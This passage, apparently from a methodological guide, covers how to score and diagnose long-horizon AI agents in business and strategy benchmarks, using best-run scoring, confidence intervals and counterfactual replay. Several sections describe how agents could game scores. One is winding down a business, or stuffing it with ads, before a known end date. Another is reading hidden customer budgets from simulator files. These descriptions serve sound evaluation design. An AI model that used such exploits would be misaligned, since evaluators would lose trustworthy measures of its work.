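The NetHack case matters most for tests of irreversible choices. Submitting the same program twice should give the same score if the seed is fixed. Otherwise, each submission plays a new random game, and only the best score counts.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 311 draws is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. A careful program that averages 500 with a standard deviation of 50 would have a best score of about 645, while a reckless one that averages 450 with a standard deviation of 300 would reach about 1,320. The reckless program does worse on a typical attempt, but its extra deaths don't lower its best score. Any test that keeps the best of many attempts therefore rewards risk. Averaging each submission over several hidden seeds makes lucky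 scores rarer, but the evaluator should also report the average or final submission. The published EdgeBench curves still track the best score so far.

The EdgeBench team also separates the agent's workspace from the judge. The agent works in one container, an isolated software environment, and the judge copies the agent's submission into a second container that holds the hidden tests. The team acknowledges that these measures won't stop every attack.

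Simulated businesses need the same separation. If an agent can run commands on the machine that hosts the simulator, it may be able to read customers' hidden budgets from a file. If the score jumps suddenly without a matching change in the agent's plan, evaluators should be suspicious and rerun that strategy on a new seed.

### What a run costs

In CEO-Bench, one run can cost anything from about a dollar to several hundred. These are the fees for the best run of several models:

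| Model | Fees | Days the company survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $348 | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $265 | 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $153 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $68 | 500 |
| Grok 4.20 | $3.64 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $1.19 | 150 |

The two cheapest runs cost little partly because the company went bankrupt early. A budget based on a weak model's runs may therefore be too small for a stronger model that keeps the company in business to the end. Three runs of each of the top three models would cost about $2,300 if every run cost as much as the best one.

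Each CivBench game costs $31 to $229 and takes two to eight hours, so repeating the 23 games that Andrews and colleagues analysed would cost about $700 to $5,300 and take 46 to 184 hours on one computer. New games require a licensed copy of Civilization VI, but anyone can recalculate the published metrics from the released logs without one.

Scripted baselines need no calls to a language model, so it makes sense to run them first. They can expose a broken rule or an impossible economy before the evaluator pays for any agent runs.

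### A checklist before the first full run

- Ask the agent what ends the run and what a failure costs, and compare its answers with the simulator's code.
- Run a short pilot with two memory settings, and read the notes the agent keeps.
- Count the commands per turn.
- Offer each counterpart an absurd promise.
- Add one irrelevant query to a scripted run and check that nobody's luck changes.
- Tune baselines on seeds that the agents will never face.
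- Try to read the hidden information with the agent's own tools.
- Set the budget for a run that survives to the last day.

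## Scoring runs and comparing agents

On the same set of CEO-Bench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second of 16 models by the final cash of its best run, but eleventh by the average number of days its company survived. Evaluators therefore need to choose a score that matches the planning fault they are looking for, and run the test enough times to tell a real difference from luck.

### What each score detects

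| Score | Detects | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance | Decisions that lost money by the end of the run | Risks that happened not to go wrong, and damage that would appear later |
| Share of runs ending in ruin | Betting the company, or running out of cash | Excessive caution, and the cause of the ruin |
| Survival time | How early a plan collapses | Slow decline |
| Shortfall from an oracle | Missed opportunities | Whether the agent could have known about them |
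| Partial credit | Progress on tasks the agent doesn't finish | Whether the agent could still have finished |
| Process metrics | A specific lapse, such as not checking on rivals | Whether the lapse changed the result |

Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 were the only models in CEO-Bench that avoided bankruptcy for 500 days in every run. The highest balance any of them achieved was $365,346, little more than a third of the starting money. Survival time is more useful than final balance for comparing weak agents. GLM 5.1 and Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in every run, so both have a final balance of zero, but GLM 5.1 lasted 156 days on average and Grok 4.20 lasted 36.

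A final balance also leaves out what happened on the way. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in CEO-Bench, yet the only run it completed ended with $33,260. Fan and colleagues measure such losses in E-Commerce Bench by dividing the largest fall in an agent's assets by their peak. Five of the 18 models gave back more than half of their peak on average, and these included all four that ever went bankrupt. (A bankrupt run has a large fall almost by definition, so the overlap is partly built in.)

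A ruin rate combines failures that have different causes. Seventeen of the 90 runs in E-Commerce Bench had an overdrawn bank account at some point, for a total of 177 days. On 66 of those days, the agent had enough in its platform wallet to cover the shortfall and only needed to withdraw it. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17 because the agents had spent too much before any revenue was available to withdraw.

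A score that measures how far an agent falls short of an oracle needs a sensible zero point. Fan and colleagues score each purchase from an honest supplier between 0, for paying the market price, and 1, for paying the supplier's hidden minimum. An agent that accepts every opening quote gets about 0.5 without bargaining, so the models' averages of 0.60 to 0.81 are less impressive than they look. The score also omits the 10.9% of negotiations that agents opened but never finished.

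Process metrics are most informative when the evaluator knows the right answer. Chen and colleagues measure how much of an agent's advertising money goes to the channel that works best for each group of customers. Random choice would give 20%; Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored above that, and three weaker models scored below it. They also measure planning by how often the word "if" appears in an agent's notes. The stronger models used it more, but a model could raise this score by writing longer sentences.

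### Running down the business before the end

An agent that is scored on final cash and knows the end date has no financial reason to make an investment that won't earn back its cost by then. If $10,000 of advertising brings in customers who add $1,000 a week to profits, starting four weeks later, it takes 14 weeks to break even. The agent therefore gains nothing by buying that advertising in the last 14 weeks, even if the customers would have stayed for years.

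The same reasoning applies to looking after existing customers, who pay every 30 days in CEO-Bench. Once a customer has paid their last bill before the test ends on day 500, any money the agent spends on keeping them satisfied lowers its score. The agent would also score higher if it then filled the product with advertisements, because these bring in revenue every day and the resulting cancellations would come too late to count.

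Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week of its best run, but it planned for the end date. On day 469 it wrote a cash projection program in which weekly operations spending fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers left at the end of their best runs. The end date can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.6 Sol's last customers were gone by day 420, when there was still time to bill them at least twice more.

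Opus's own records suggest that it was also losing customers unintentionally. On day 231 it analysed about 16,000 customers whose bills had come due within a seven-day part of the billing cycle, and about 85% of them had cancelled. The final balance of $2.40 million would be the same whether the agent had chosen to wind the business down or had failed to keep its customers and then stopped spending. A final cash score does not penalise the agent in either case for leaving no business behind.

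One remedy is to add the value of what remains. Imagine that company A ends with $2.4 million and no customers, while company B ends with $2.0 million and 5,000 customers who each bring in $20 of profit a month. If 10% of them leave every month, their future profits are worth

5,000 × $20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $900,000

and B comes out ahead with $2.9 million. If 30% leave every month, the customers are worth only about $233,000, and A wins. The evaluator's assumption about cancellations decides the ranking.

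A large customer base may also be worth very little. Fable 5 had about 7,000 customers on day 469. It projected that its cash would grow by about $8,500 the following week if 85% of the customers due to renew did so, and fall by about $53,000 if only 65% did. It already had $12.6 million in the bank, so almost any reasonable valuation of those customers would barely change its score.

Before calculating the score, E-Commerce Bench's simulator cancels unshipped orders, deducts refunds for goods that customers are going to return, and releases the money the platform still holds. An agent therefore can't gain by shipping defective goods in the last week of December and leaving the refunds until January. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, though, so a sensible agent lets its stock run down as the year ends.

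Hiding the end date, or drawing it at random as described under "Setting up a run", prevents an agent from timing its withdrawal. But the score still counts only cash, so an agent can score lower just because the run happens to end soon after it makes a large investment. Averaging the balance over several undisclosed dates reduces the effect of this bad luck.

A more direct solution is to hand every company to the same scripted manager after the agent's last day, run the simulation for another six months, and then count the cash. This avoids having to estimate what a customer is worth. The drawback is that the script may manage some kinds of company badly, such as one that depends on negotiated contracts. Even so, this seems the best way to test whether an agent can run a lasting business. Cash on the agent's last day is a fair score if the task is to make as much money as possible by a fixed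 date and then close.

### Partial credit

When almost every agent fails, a pass rate says little about which agents came close. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 tasks to complete from a command line, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a scientific figure. The usual time limit was 90 minutes. At the end of each run, a program checks the subtasks and calculates

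R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

where r is the score for a subtask, from 0 to 1, w is its weight, and K is the number of subtasks. Hidden checks carry most of the weight, so an agent can't earn much by fixing only the examples it can see.

An agent passes if R is at least 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs passed, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491, or 62.8%, earned some credit but would count as failures under a pass rate. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but Kimi's average credit was 0.25 and Grok's was 0.10. Ranking the models by pass rate gives a somewhat different order from ranking them by average credit, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

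Partial credit also helps separate slow agents from agents that stop too soon. Li and colleagues report that 79% of unsuccessful runs ended because time ran out, though this figure covers only 660 of the 732 runs that fell short of a pass. In 14 others, the agent declared itself finished with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. On one task, seven models stopped at between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Stopping is irreversible in this test, and those agents could have used the remaining time to check their work again.

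Partial credit can score an agent that has made the task impossible above one that can still finish it. In the Sokoban room shown earlier, an agent can push box A into the corner, which makes the puzzle impossible, and then deliver box B. If each delivered box is worth half a point, this agent scores 0.5. An agent that has walked around box A and is about to push it the right way scores 0, even though it can still solve the puzzle.

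To prevent this, the evaluator can check whether success is still possible from the state in which the run ended. A solver can check this in a small environment. For a large environment, the evaluator can use saved copies, as when sorting repairable mistakes from permanent ones. The evaluator can then report both the average credit and the share of runs that ended in a dead end.

This check would also be useful for *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. Li and colleagues treat the 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95 as evidence of real progress, and many probably are. But a program that scores 0.92 might need one more line of code, or it might need a new design built from scratch. Agents can usually rewrite their files, so needing a new design costs them time and isn't strictly a dead end, but an agent with ten minutes left doesn't have time to start again.

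### Asking the agent for a forecast

The four-week cash forecasts in CEO-Bench test foresight more directly than any score based on results, because the evaluator can check them before anyone knows whether the overall strategy worked. Chen and colleagues use the percentage error:

error = |forecast − actual cash| / actual cash

If the agent predicts $800,000 and has $640,000 four weeks later, the error is 25%.

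This measure doesn't work well when a company is close to bankruptcy, because dividing by a tiny balance produces an enormous error and dividing by zero is impossible. The survival times for Grok 4.20 imply that one of its runs ended on day 14, before its first forecast came due. An evaluator could divide by the starting cash instead. They could also ask the agent for the probability of bankruptcy within four weeks and score the answer by its squared error (the Brier score), where lower is better. An agent that gives a 10% chance shortly before going bankrupt scores 0.81, while one that gives 70% scores 0.09.

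An agent's forecasts can also be accurate because its business is easy to predict. A company that has stopped investing loses about the same amount each week, so a straight line predicts its cash quite well. The evaluator should compare each forecast with a simple one, such as today's cash plus four times last week's change. An agent that can't beat this simple forecast hasn't shown much foresight, even if its errors are small.

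The published comparison covers only the first four weeks of forecasts, which is a short time in this simulation. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 and only much later grew to $12.63 million. An agent could do well on the comparison by knowing what it was about to spend, without knowing whether the spending would pay off. Asking for a 26-week forecast as well would test whether it knew that too.

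### What three runs can establish

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs of CEO-Bench ended with $11.3 million, and the other two ended in bankruptcy. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, the best result is $11.3 million, the mean is about $3.8 million, and the median is zero. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which makes this agent look successful. An agent with a one-in-three chance of a good run has a 70% chance of getting at least one in three attempts and a 98% chance in ten, so running the test more often tends to raise its best-run score.

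The bankruptcy rate is very uncertain. To find a 95% interval, let p be the true chance of bankruptcy and look for the lowest and highest values that fit the result reasonably well. The lower limit is the p at which two or more bankruptcies in three runs would happen only 2.5% of the time:

3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 9%

The upper limit is the p at which two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

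1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 99%

The same method gives these intervals for every possible result of three runs:

| Bankruptcies in three runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 71% |
| 1 | 1% to 91% |
| 2 | 9% to 99% |
| 3 | 29% to 100% |

Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt in its three runs, but that result is compatible with a true bankruptcy rate of 71%. All four intervals overlap, so three runs are too few to show that any model in CEO-Bench goes bankrupt more often than another.

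The usual interval for a mean works even less well on such lopsided results. For GPT-5.6 Sol it runs from about −$12.5 million to $20 million, although the simulation stops as soon as cash drops below zero. Another method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much their means vary. Here it gives an interval from zero to $11.3 million, which is just the range of the data, and a bootstrap interval can never extend above the best observed result. The bootstrap becomes useful with a few dozen runs. With only three, the evaluator should report all three balances and omit the interval for the mean.

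Every run used the same seed, so all of these figures describe a single market. Repeating that seed a hundred times would make the figures precise for that market but would provide no information about other markets.

If an evaluator uses S seeds with K runs on each, the variance of an agent's average result is

σ²_market / S + σ²_agent / (S × K)

Here σ_market is the standard deviation caused by differences between markets, and σ_agent is the standard deviation between runs in the same market. Suppose both are $1 million and the evaluator has a budget for 12 runs. If all 12 use one seed, their average estimates the agent's performance across markets with a standard error of $1.04 million. If each uses a different seed, the standard error falls to $0.41 million. It is therefore better to use most runs on new seeds, with a few repeats to measure how much the agent varies in the same market.

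### Comparing two agents

Both agents should face the same seeds, and the evaluator should compare them seed by seed. Suppose agents A and B each run once on eight seeds, and A finishes with more money on seven. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any given seed, and a result at least this one-sided would occur with probability

2 × (8 + 1) / 2⁸ ≈ 7%

If agents A and B were equally good, the probability that one of them would win all eight seeds is 0.8%. This sign test suits skewed results because an $11 million run counts as only one win. The evaluator leaves out any seed on which both agents go bankrupt. However, A could win seven seeds by $1,000 each and lose the eighth by $5 million, so the evaluator also reports the average difference alongside the number of wins.

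Andrews and colleagues tested whether the three wins in 23 CivBench games could show a difference between the four models. If all four had the same chance of winning, the wins would be spread at least this unevenly 53% of the time.

The researchers then tried 13 other measures, including the number of cities and the income from science, on the 19 games played on the standard map. On most measures, games by the same model differed about as much as games by different models. The clearest exception was the share of the map the agent had explored by turn 100 (p = 0.0065). But with 13 measures, at least one is fairly likely to stand out by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 13 to allow for this gives about 0.08, and Andrews and colleagues rightly call the finding exploratory.

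Counting many decisions from each run only partly solves the problem. CivBench's scores for keeping to a plan use 142 commitments from 13 games, and the published intervals assume that the commitments are independent. But commitments from one game share the same map, opponents and earlier mistakes. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the 142 commitments would carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. Resampling whole games instead of single commitments would account for this correlation.

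Detecting a difference between two agents' ruin rates takes far more runs than most benchmarks provide. If one agent goes bankrupt in 20% of runs and another in 50%, an evaluator needs nearly 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run cost $153, so that many runs of one model could cost as much as $6,000.

### Reporting the mean and the ruin rate together

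If bankruptcies count as zero, the mean depends on two things:

mean = (1 − ruin rate) × average balance of the surviving runs

An agent that always earns $3.8 million and an agent that earns $11.3 million a third of the time and nothing otherwise have almost the same mean earnings. A person choosing one to run their only company would have good reason to prefer the first.

E-Commerce Bench presents a similar choice between two models. GPT-5.5 came third by average final assets, with ¥702,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth, with ¥498,000. But GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, and Opus 4.8 in none. With five runs each, the 95% intervals for their bankruptcy rates are 5% to 85% and 0% to 52%, so this difference could be due to chance.

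Ranking by the mean alone also encourages agents to keep little money in reserve. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two highest earners had the smallest average bank balances. The three models that always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. In a simulation with mild shocks, keeping a small reserve usually works well, and a handful of runs may not include a shock severe enough to expose the risk.

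Someone funding a hundred shops might still prefer the agent with the higher mean, but they can count on the successes to pay for the failures only if the shops fail independently. A hundred copies of one model could easily make the same mistake in the same week. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5's two bankruptcies came on the same simulated day, after the same kind of overspending.

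## Finding the decision that caused a failure

The last mistake in a failed run is the easiest to find because it comes just before the loss in the log. In the YC-Bench bankruptcy described at the beginning, that mistake was accepting a contract with six days of cash left, but the contract left unfinished since March may already have made bankruptcy unavoidable. An evaluator can't tell from the log which decision mattered, but can find out by rerunning the rest of the year from an earlier point, a method known as counterfactual replay.

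### Restarting from saved states

The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the run at regular points, such as the start of each week. Each save includes the environment and the agent's conversation and notes.
2. From each save, let the same agent continue to the end 20 times, with new random events each time.
3. Calculate the share of continuations that succeed.
4. Find the week in which that share falls most, then repeat the process with saves between the decisions made in that week.

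The share estimates V^π(s), the chance of success from state s if policy π makes all later decisions. Here π is the agent itself, whereas the V* used earlier assumes the best possible decisions.

Suppose an agent's startup went bankrupt in spring, and a continuation succeeds if the company survives the year.

| Restart from | Successes out of 20 | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Week 8 | 16 | 80% |
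| Week 9 | 15 | 75% |
| Week 10 | 6 | 30% |

The chance of success falls by 45 percentage points between weeks 9 and 10. The standard error of that fall is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.14

so the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 73 points. The 5-point fall from week 8 to week 9 has an interval of −21 to 31 points, so there may have been no fall at all.

An evaluator who tests every week of the year and picks the largest fall will tend to overestimate its size. Even if the true chance stayed at 75% all year, the largest fall among the 51 weekly changes would appear to be about 30 points on average. The evaluator should therefore run a fresh set of continuations from weeks 9 and 10 before blaming anything that happened between them.

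The agent may also have been unlucky that week. To check, the evaluator runs 20 continuations from week 9, repeating the agent's original decisions for that week but drawing new random events each time. If about 15 succeed, the decisions were sound and the original events were unfavourable. If only about six succeed, the decisions caused the failure.

A stronger policy can show whether the damage was repairable. If it takes over at week 10 and succeeds in 17 of 20 continuations, the company was still in reasonable shape and the agent failed to recover. If the stronger policy also usually fails, this suggests the damage was hard to repair by week 10, though recovery was still possible, because the agent succeeded from there six times.

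Seeing 20 failures in 20 runs from a later week would not prove a dead end. A policy with a 14% chance of success would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, and another policy might succeed using moves that neither of these policies tried. Proof requires a program that checks every possibility, as in the small Sokoban room.

This comparison is fair only if both policies have the same information. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts both arms of a recovery experiment from identical copies of the agent's context and files. It also gives both the same record of the earlier failure, so that knowing what went wrong doesn't favor either arm. The arms differ only in whether the agent may return to an earlier point.

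### When the first mistake did no harm

A common way to debug agents is to have a person or a language model read the log and mark the first mistake. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this method with replay in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They ran two open-weight agents on 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, measured the chance of success along 107 failed runs, and asked four leading models to find the mistakes.

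At 66% of the steps the models marked, the chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The newest judges also found mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs, which helps explain these results. An agent that edits the wrong file and corrects it after the next test has made a mistake, but that mistake didn't make it fail the task.

Restarting from the point that replay identified raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting from the point a judge labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. These agents could usually undo a bad edit, so first mistakes may matter more in a simulated business.

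*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replay to score the diagnosis itself. A model reads a failed run and names one step and an action to replace it. The environment is reset to just before that step, the replacement action is carried out, and the original agent continues on its own. The model's score is the share of repeated replays in which the agent completes the task, so a plausible explanation earns nothing if the replacement never leads to success.

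Some failures happen only after more than one mistake. Suppose an agent runs a company that has an 80% chance of surviving if it accepts neither of two risky contracts, 70% if it accepts either one, and 10% if it accepts both. If the agent accepts both, removing either contract would raise the chance by 60 percentage points. Adding these effects gives 120 points, although the two contracts together lowered the chance by only 70.

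*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for such cases, which average each decision's effect over every order in which the decisions could be added. Adding the first contract causes a loss of 10 points if the other is absent and 60 if it is present, an average of 35. The second contract gets the same share, so the two shares now add up to the full loss of 70 points.

### A score that points the wrong way

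An evaluator who looks for the moment the score drops, instead of replaying the run, can be badly misled. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Freeciv, where a player's score depends on things like citizens, technologies and wonders. Under the rules the paper mainly uses, training settlers removes two citizens from a city, so an agent that is about to found a new city can look worse than one that is standing still.

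Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher score now has the lower score at the end of the game. To find the final scores, they built CivHarness, a system that saves a game, branches from the save and plays on. Freeciv's built-in computer players finished the game eight times from each position, and the average final score was the position's value. A pair counted only if the two values differed by more than twice their combined standard error.

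In Freeciv, 26% of these pairs were traps. The rate was 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. Across eight games, the rate ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello, where the visible score was the lead in discs and one move can flip many discs. The rate therefore depends on both the game and how informative the chosen score is.

These pairs mostly compare different games, so a better starting location might explain some of the traps. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared runs with the same map, opponents and starting save. Between 18% and 23% of those pairs were still traps up to turn 69, and 7% to 10% were traps after that.

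#### Predicting the result of a replay

Playing every position to the end eight times is slow, so Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, CivTelescope, to predict which of two positions would do better. The model's input is a text description of each position, including every player's score and the agent's own gold, technologies, cities and units. Its training set contained 10,800 pairs, labelled with the final scores from the replays and from an agent's own games.

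On trap pairs from new games, CivTelescope chose correctly 77.5% of the time. Five frontier models and CivTelescope's base model, which lacked the extra training, chose correctly 26% to 34% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the visible score was misleading these models. Warning the frontier models in the prompt that the score could mislead them raised their accuracy to only 32% to 38%.

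Accuracy on traps alone can exaggerate the problem, because the test includes only pairs on which the score is wrong. The last column below weights the published accuracies to match Freeciv, where 26% of pairs were traps.

| How the better position is chosen | Trap pairs | Other pairs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher current score | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.3% | 81.8% | 69% |
| CivTelescope | 77.5% | 87.8% | 85% |

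By this estimate, GPT-6 Astra does slightly worse than simply reading the scoreboard, and CivTelescope does clearly better than both.

The replays appear to have made the difference. Liu and colleagues trained two otherwise identical judges on a smaller set of pairs. The judge that learned from replay results got 61.0% of traps right, while the one that learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions got 39.1%. Under a different set of Freeciv rules, CivTelescope's accuracy on traps dropped to 59.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.8% under those rules, and the gap could be due to chance.

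#### Training a player on those predictions

Liu and colleagues then used CivTelescope to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to play the game. They compared each position with a few reference positions whose final scores they knew. If CivTelescope gave a position an average 70% chance of beating them, its value Φ was the score 70% of the way up their ranking. The agent's feedback for a decision came largely from the changes that followed in Φ:

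Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

An agent can therefore get credit for founding a city before the city raises the agent's score. The feedback also included the real final score, so the agent couldn't do well in training just by scoring well with CivTelescope.

Training began near the end of the game and moved to earlier starting points in four phases. The table shows how much the final score improved during each phase, averaged over three training runs and measured on 45 new games.

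| Turns left | Feedback from final score only | Feedback from current score | Feedback from CivTelescope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |
| 120 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 2.77 |

CivTelescope helped most with 80 turns left, when traps were common and it could already rank positions fairly well. In the opening turns, its rankings were little better than guesses. For the full game, Liu and colleagues therefore tested two versions that started with one of the simpler kinds of feedback and switched gradually to CivTelescope around turn 35. These versions gained 5.21 and 5.15 points.

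However, the advantage almost disappears in the final scores. After all four phases, the best mixed version averaged 23.35, compared with 23.29 for training on the current score and 23.21 for training on the final score. CivTelescope used alone averaged 21.30, and its player was eliminated in 9.7% of games, more than twice as often as players trained on either score. Each method began a phase where its own previous phase had ended. CivTelescope had gained less with 40 turns left, so part of its large gain with 80 turns left may have been catching up.

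All the trained agents did much better than the untrained model, which scored 7.38, and than Liu and colleagues' version of the SAGA agent, which scored 13.23 with the same model. The study gives strong evidence that replays can reveal value the current score misses, but weak evidence that training on this value produces a better player over a full game.

Evaluators can use the same harness to measure the value of one decision. They could restore a game at turn 40, build walls in one set of branches and a granary in the other, and compare the average final scores. This would show whether the missing walls in SAGA's worst games did as much harm as they appeared to.

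### Longer tasks and the labels for their failures

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks longer in controlled steps and classified what went wrong. They measured a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of useful actions that completes it. In their example, buying headphones for under $200 on a website has an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an agent clicks 50 times.

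The researchers lengthened tasks either by adding required steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, of which 1,995 failed.

Success fell sharply as tasks became longer. On the robot tasks, the GPT model's success rate dropped from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three. If each level had added one more task with the same independent 92.6% chance of success, the rate at the fourth level would have been 74%. The agent had to write its whole plan for the robots in advance, so this test, like HeroBench, doesn't measure adaptation.

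A language model then read each failed run and assigned one of seven causes:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent acts on a page that hasn't finished loading |
| Instruction | It puts a block in the matching bowl when told to use a mismatching one |
| False assumption | It invents a name to fill in a form |
| Planning error | It deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
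| Catastrophic forgetting | It ignores an instruction that is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | It loses an instruction that no longer fits in its context |
| History error accumulation | It keeps building on an early mistake as if it were correct |

Planning errors were the most common, accounting for 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations accounted for 18.3% of the GPT model's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude had more trouble with changes in the environment.

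Wang and colleagues also describe catastrophic forgetting as a dominant problem, but their breakdown by model doesn't support this. Forgetting and false assumptions together account for about 2.5% of the GPT model's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. The paper's breakdowns compare domains and models rather than task lengths, so they don't establish its claim that the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer. Some figure captions name older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is less certain which systems the percentages describe.

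The evidence that the labels are reliable comes from only 40 runs. Two experts labelled them independently, with an agreement of κ = 0.61, where

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the experts would have agreed on 40% of runs by chance, they actually agreed on about 77%. With only 40 runs, the κ between them is uncertain, ranging from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The model's labels matched one expert's more closely, at κ = 0.84, but that may only mean the two had similar labelling habits. The sample is also too small to check the rarer categories.

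Agreement wouldn't show that a label is correct about the cause, either. Wang and colleagues' rules for their worked examples favour the proximal cause, the one closest to the point where the run goes wrong. History error accumulation, the category for early mistakes that spread, appears in only 0.1% of the operating-system failures and nowhere else. Such mistakes may be that rare, but a search for the nearest cause would miss most of them even if they weren't. The labels are useful for deciding what to test next with replay.

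### Changing one condition at a time

An agent running a startup may accept the wrong contract because it planned badly, forgot the client's record, overlooked a warning or entered the wrong command. An evaluator can test for each of these causes in the same way as the memory test in "Setting up a run", by running the same agent on the same seeds with one kind of help added.

| Possible weakness | Help to add | If the agent improves |
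|---|---|---|
| Memory | Display every client's past results on each turn | It had lost information it needed |
| Perception | Put the relevant facts at the top of the status report | It had overlooked or misread them |
| Execution | Let the agent choose from a list of valid actions | It had trouble carrying out its choice |
| Planning | Force the right choice at one turning point | That choice was costing it the run |

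The last comparison is the large-scale version of forcing every method to begin with the same step in the knowledge-graph test.

Testing one kind of help at a time can miss a failure that takes two kinds to fix. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time without help, 35% with better memory, 35% with clearer reports and 80% with both, it needed to keep the information and to notice it. The evaluator should therefore test the two kinds of help most likely to matter together. Poor planning is the best remaining explanation only if the agent still fails with every kind of help except help with planning.

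*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares clean tasks with versions in which one source of information has been damaged. It uses 25 professional tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 software tasks from Toolathlon, with 12 damaged versions of each. The damaged source is the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work or the tool descriptions. To damage it, the researchers remove something important, add something irrelevant or insert an error, and they check that the task is still possible.

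Average scores across ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Among the five models with detailed results, incorrect procedures lowered scores slightly more than any other change on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request lowered them by far the most on Toolathlon. The same models had different weak points in the two settings, which a single overall score would not have shown.

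False tool descriptions especially harmed one model, Hunyuan-3-High, lowering its success rate by 21.1 points. The rate dropped by only about five points when a tool was missing or the list included one that didn't exist. Calling a missing tool produces an error message, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no signal that anything is wrong.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 pairs of runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on the clean version and failed on the damaged one. In 27 of the failed runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and use it in later work. These failures began well before they became visible in the final answer.

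However, each model attempted each version only once. An agent with a 60% chance of success on both versions of a task would pass the clean one and fail the damaged one 24% of the time by luck (0.6 × 0.4). Xu and colleagues are therefore too confident when they attribute any difference within a pair to the damage. The averages are more reliable. Repeating both versions several times would show which of the 30 failures the damage had caused.

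#### A shorter version of the same business

No model made a profit when Chen and colleagues cut CEO-Bench to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period, so a long horizon alone can't explain why agents lose money in this simulation. Forgetting over a long run isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the agents still made no profit in 50 days, when the harness clears their history about seven times, compared with about 71 times in 500 days.

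The cause of the losses is less clear. Fifty days may be too short for investments to earn back their cost, but an agent that knows the end date can choose not to invest. A policy that spends only what it must would lose a little money, so an agent that loses much more has made bad investments even for a 50-day business.

The comparison still lacks 50-day runs of that minimal policy and of the rule-based baseline, with the baseline's settings chosen again for the shorter period. If the baseline makes a profit, the agents are failing at a task that a simple plan can solve. If it also loses money, the short version may be impossible to win, and the result would be weak evidence about planning.

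The competitors cause much of the difficulty, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model tested without them. Each competitor response normally cancels between 20% and 50% of the agent's accumulated quality improvements.

### The limits of replay

*CausalFlow* (2026) notes that changing one decision means rerunning everything after it. This gets expensive in a long simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run of CEO-Bench cost $153. At that price, running twenty continuations from each of 71 weekly saves would cost about $109,000, assuming every company survived to the end and the average continuation covered half the run.

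A binary search for the fall in the chance of success uses only about seven saves and costs roughly $11,000, but it is reliable only if the chance falls once and stays down. Stopping each continuation after a month would also save money, but the evaluator would then have to judge it by the cash at that point, which can mislead in the same way as the Freeciv score.

A restart can also fail to recreate the original state. CivHarness checks that the same save, random seed and actions produce exactly the same game. Agents that use ordinary computer programs are harder to restart. Bang and colleagues rebuilt earlier states by repeating the agent's recorded clicks and keystrokes, but small differences in timing sometimes made the replay diverge from the original run. They retried up to three times and left out cases that still failed, which probably removed some of the least predictable programs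 from their sample.

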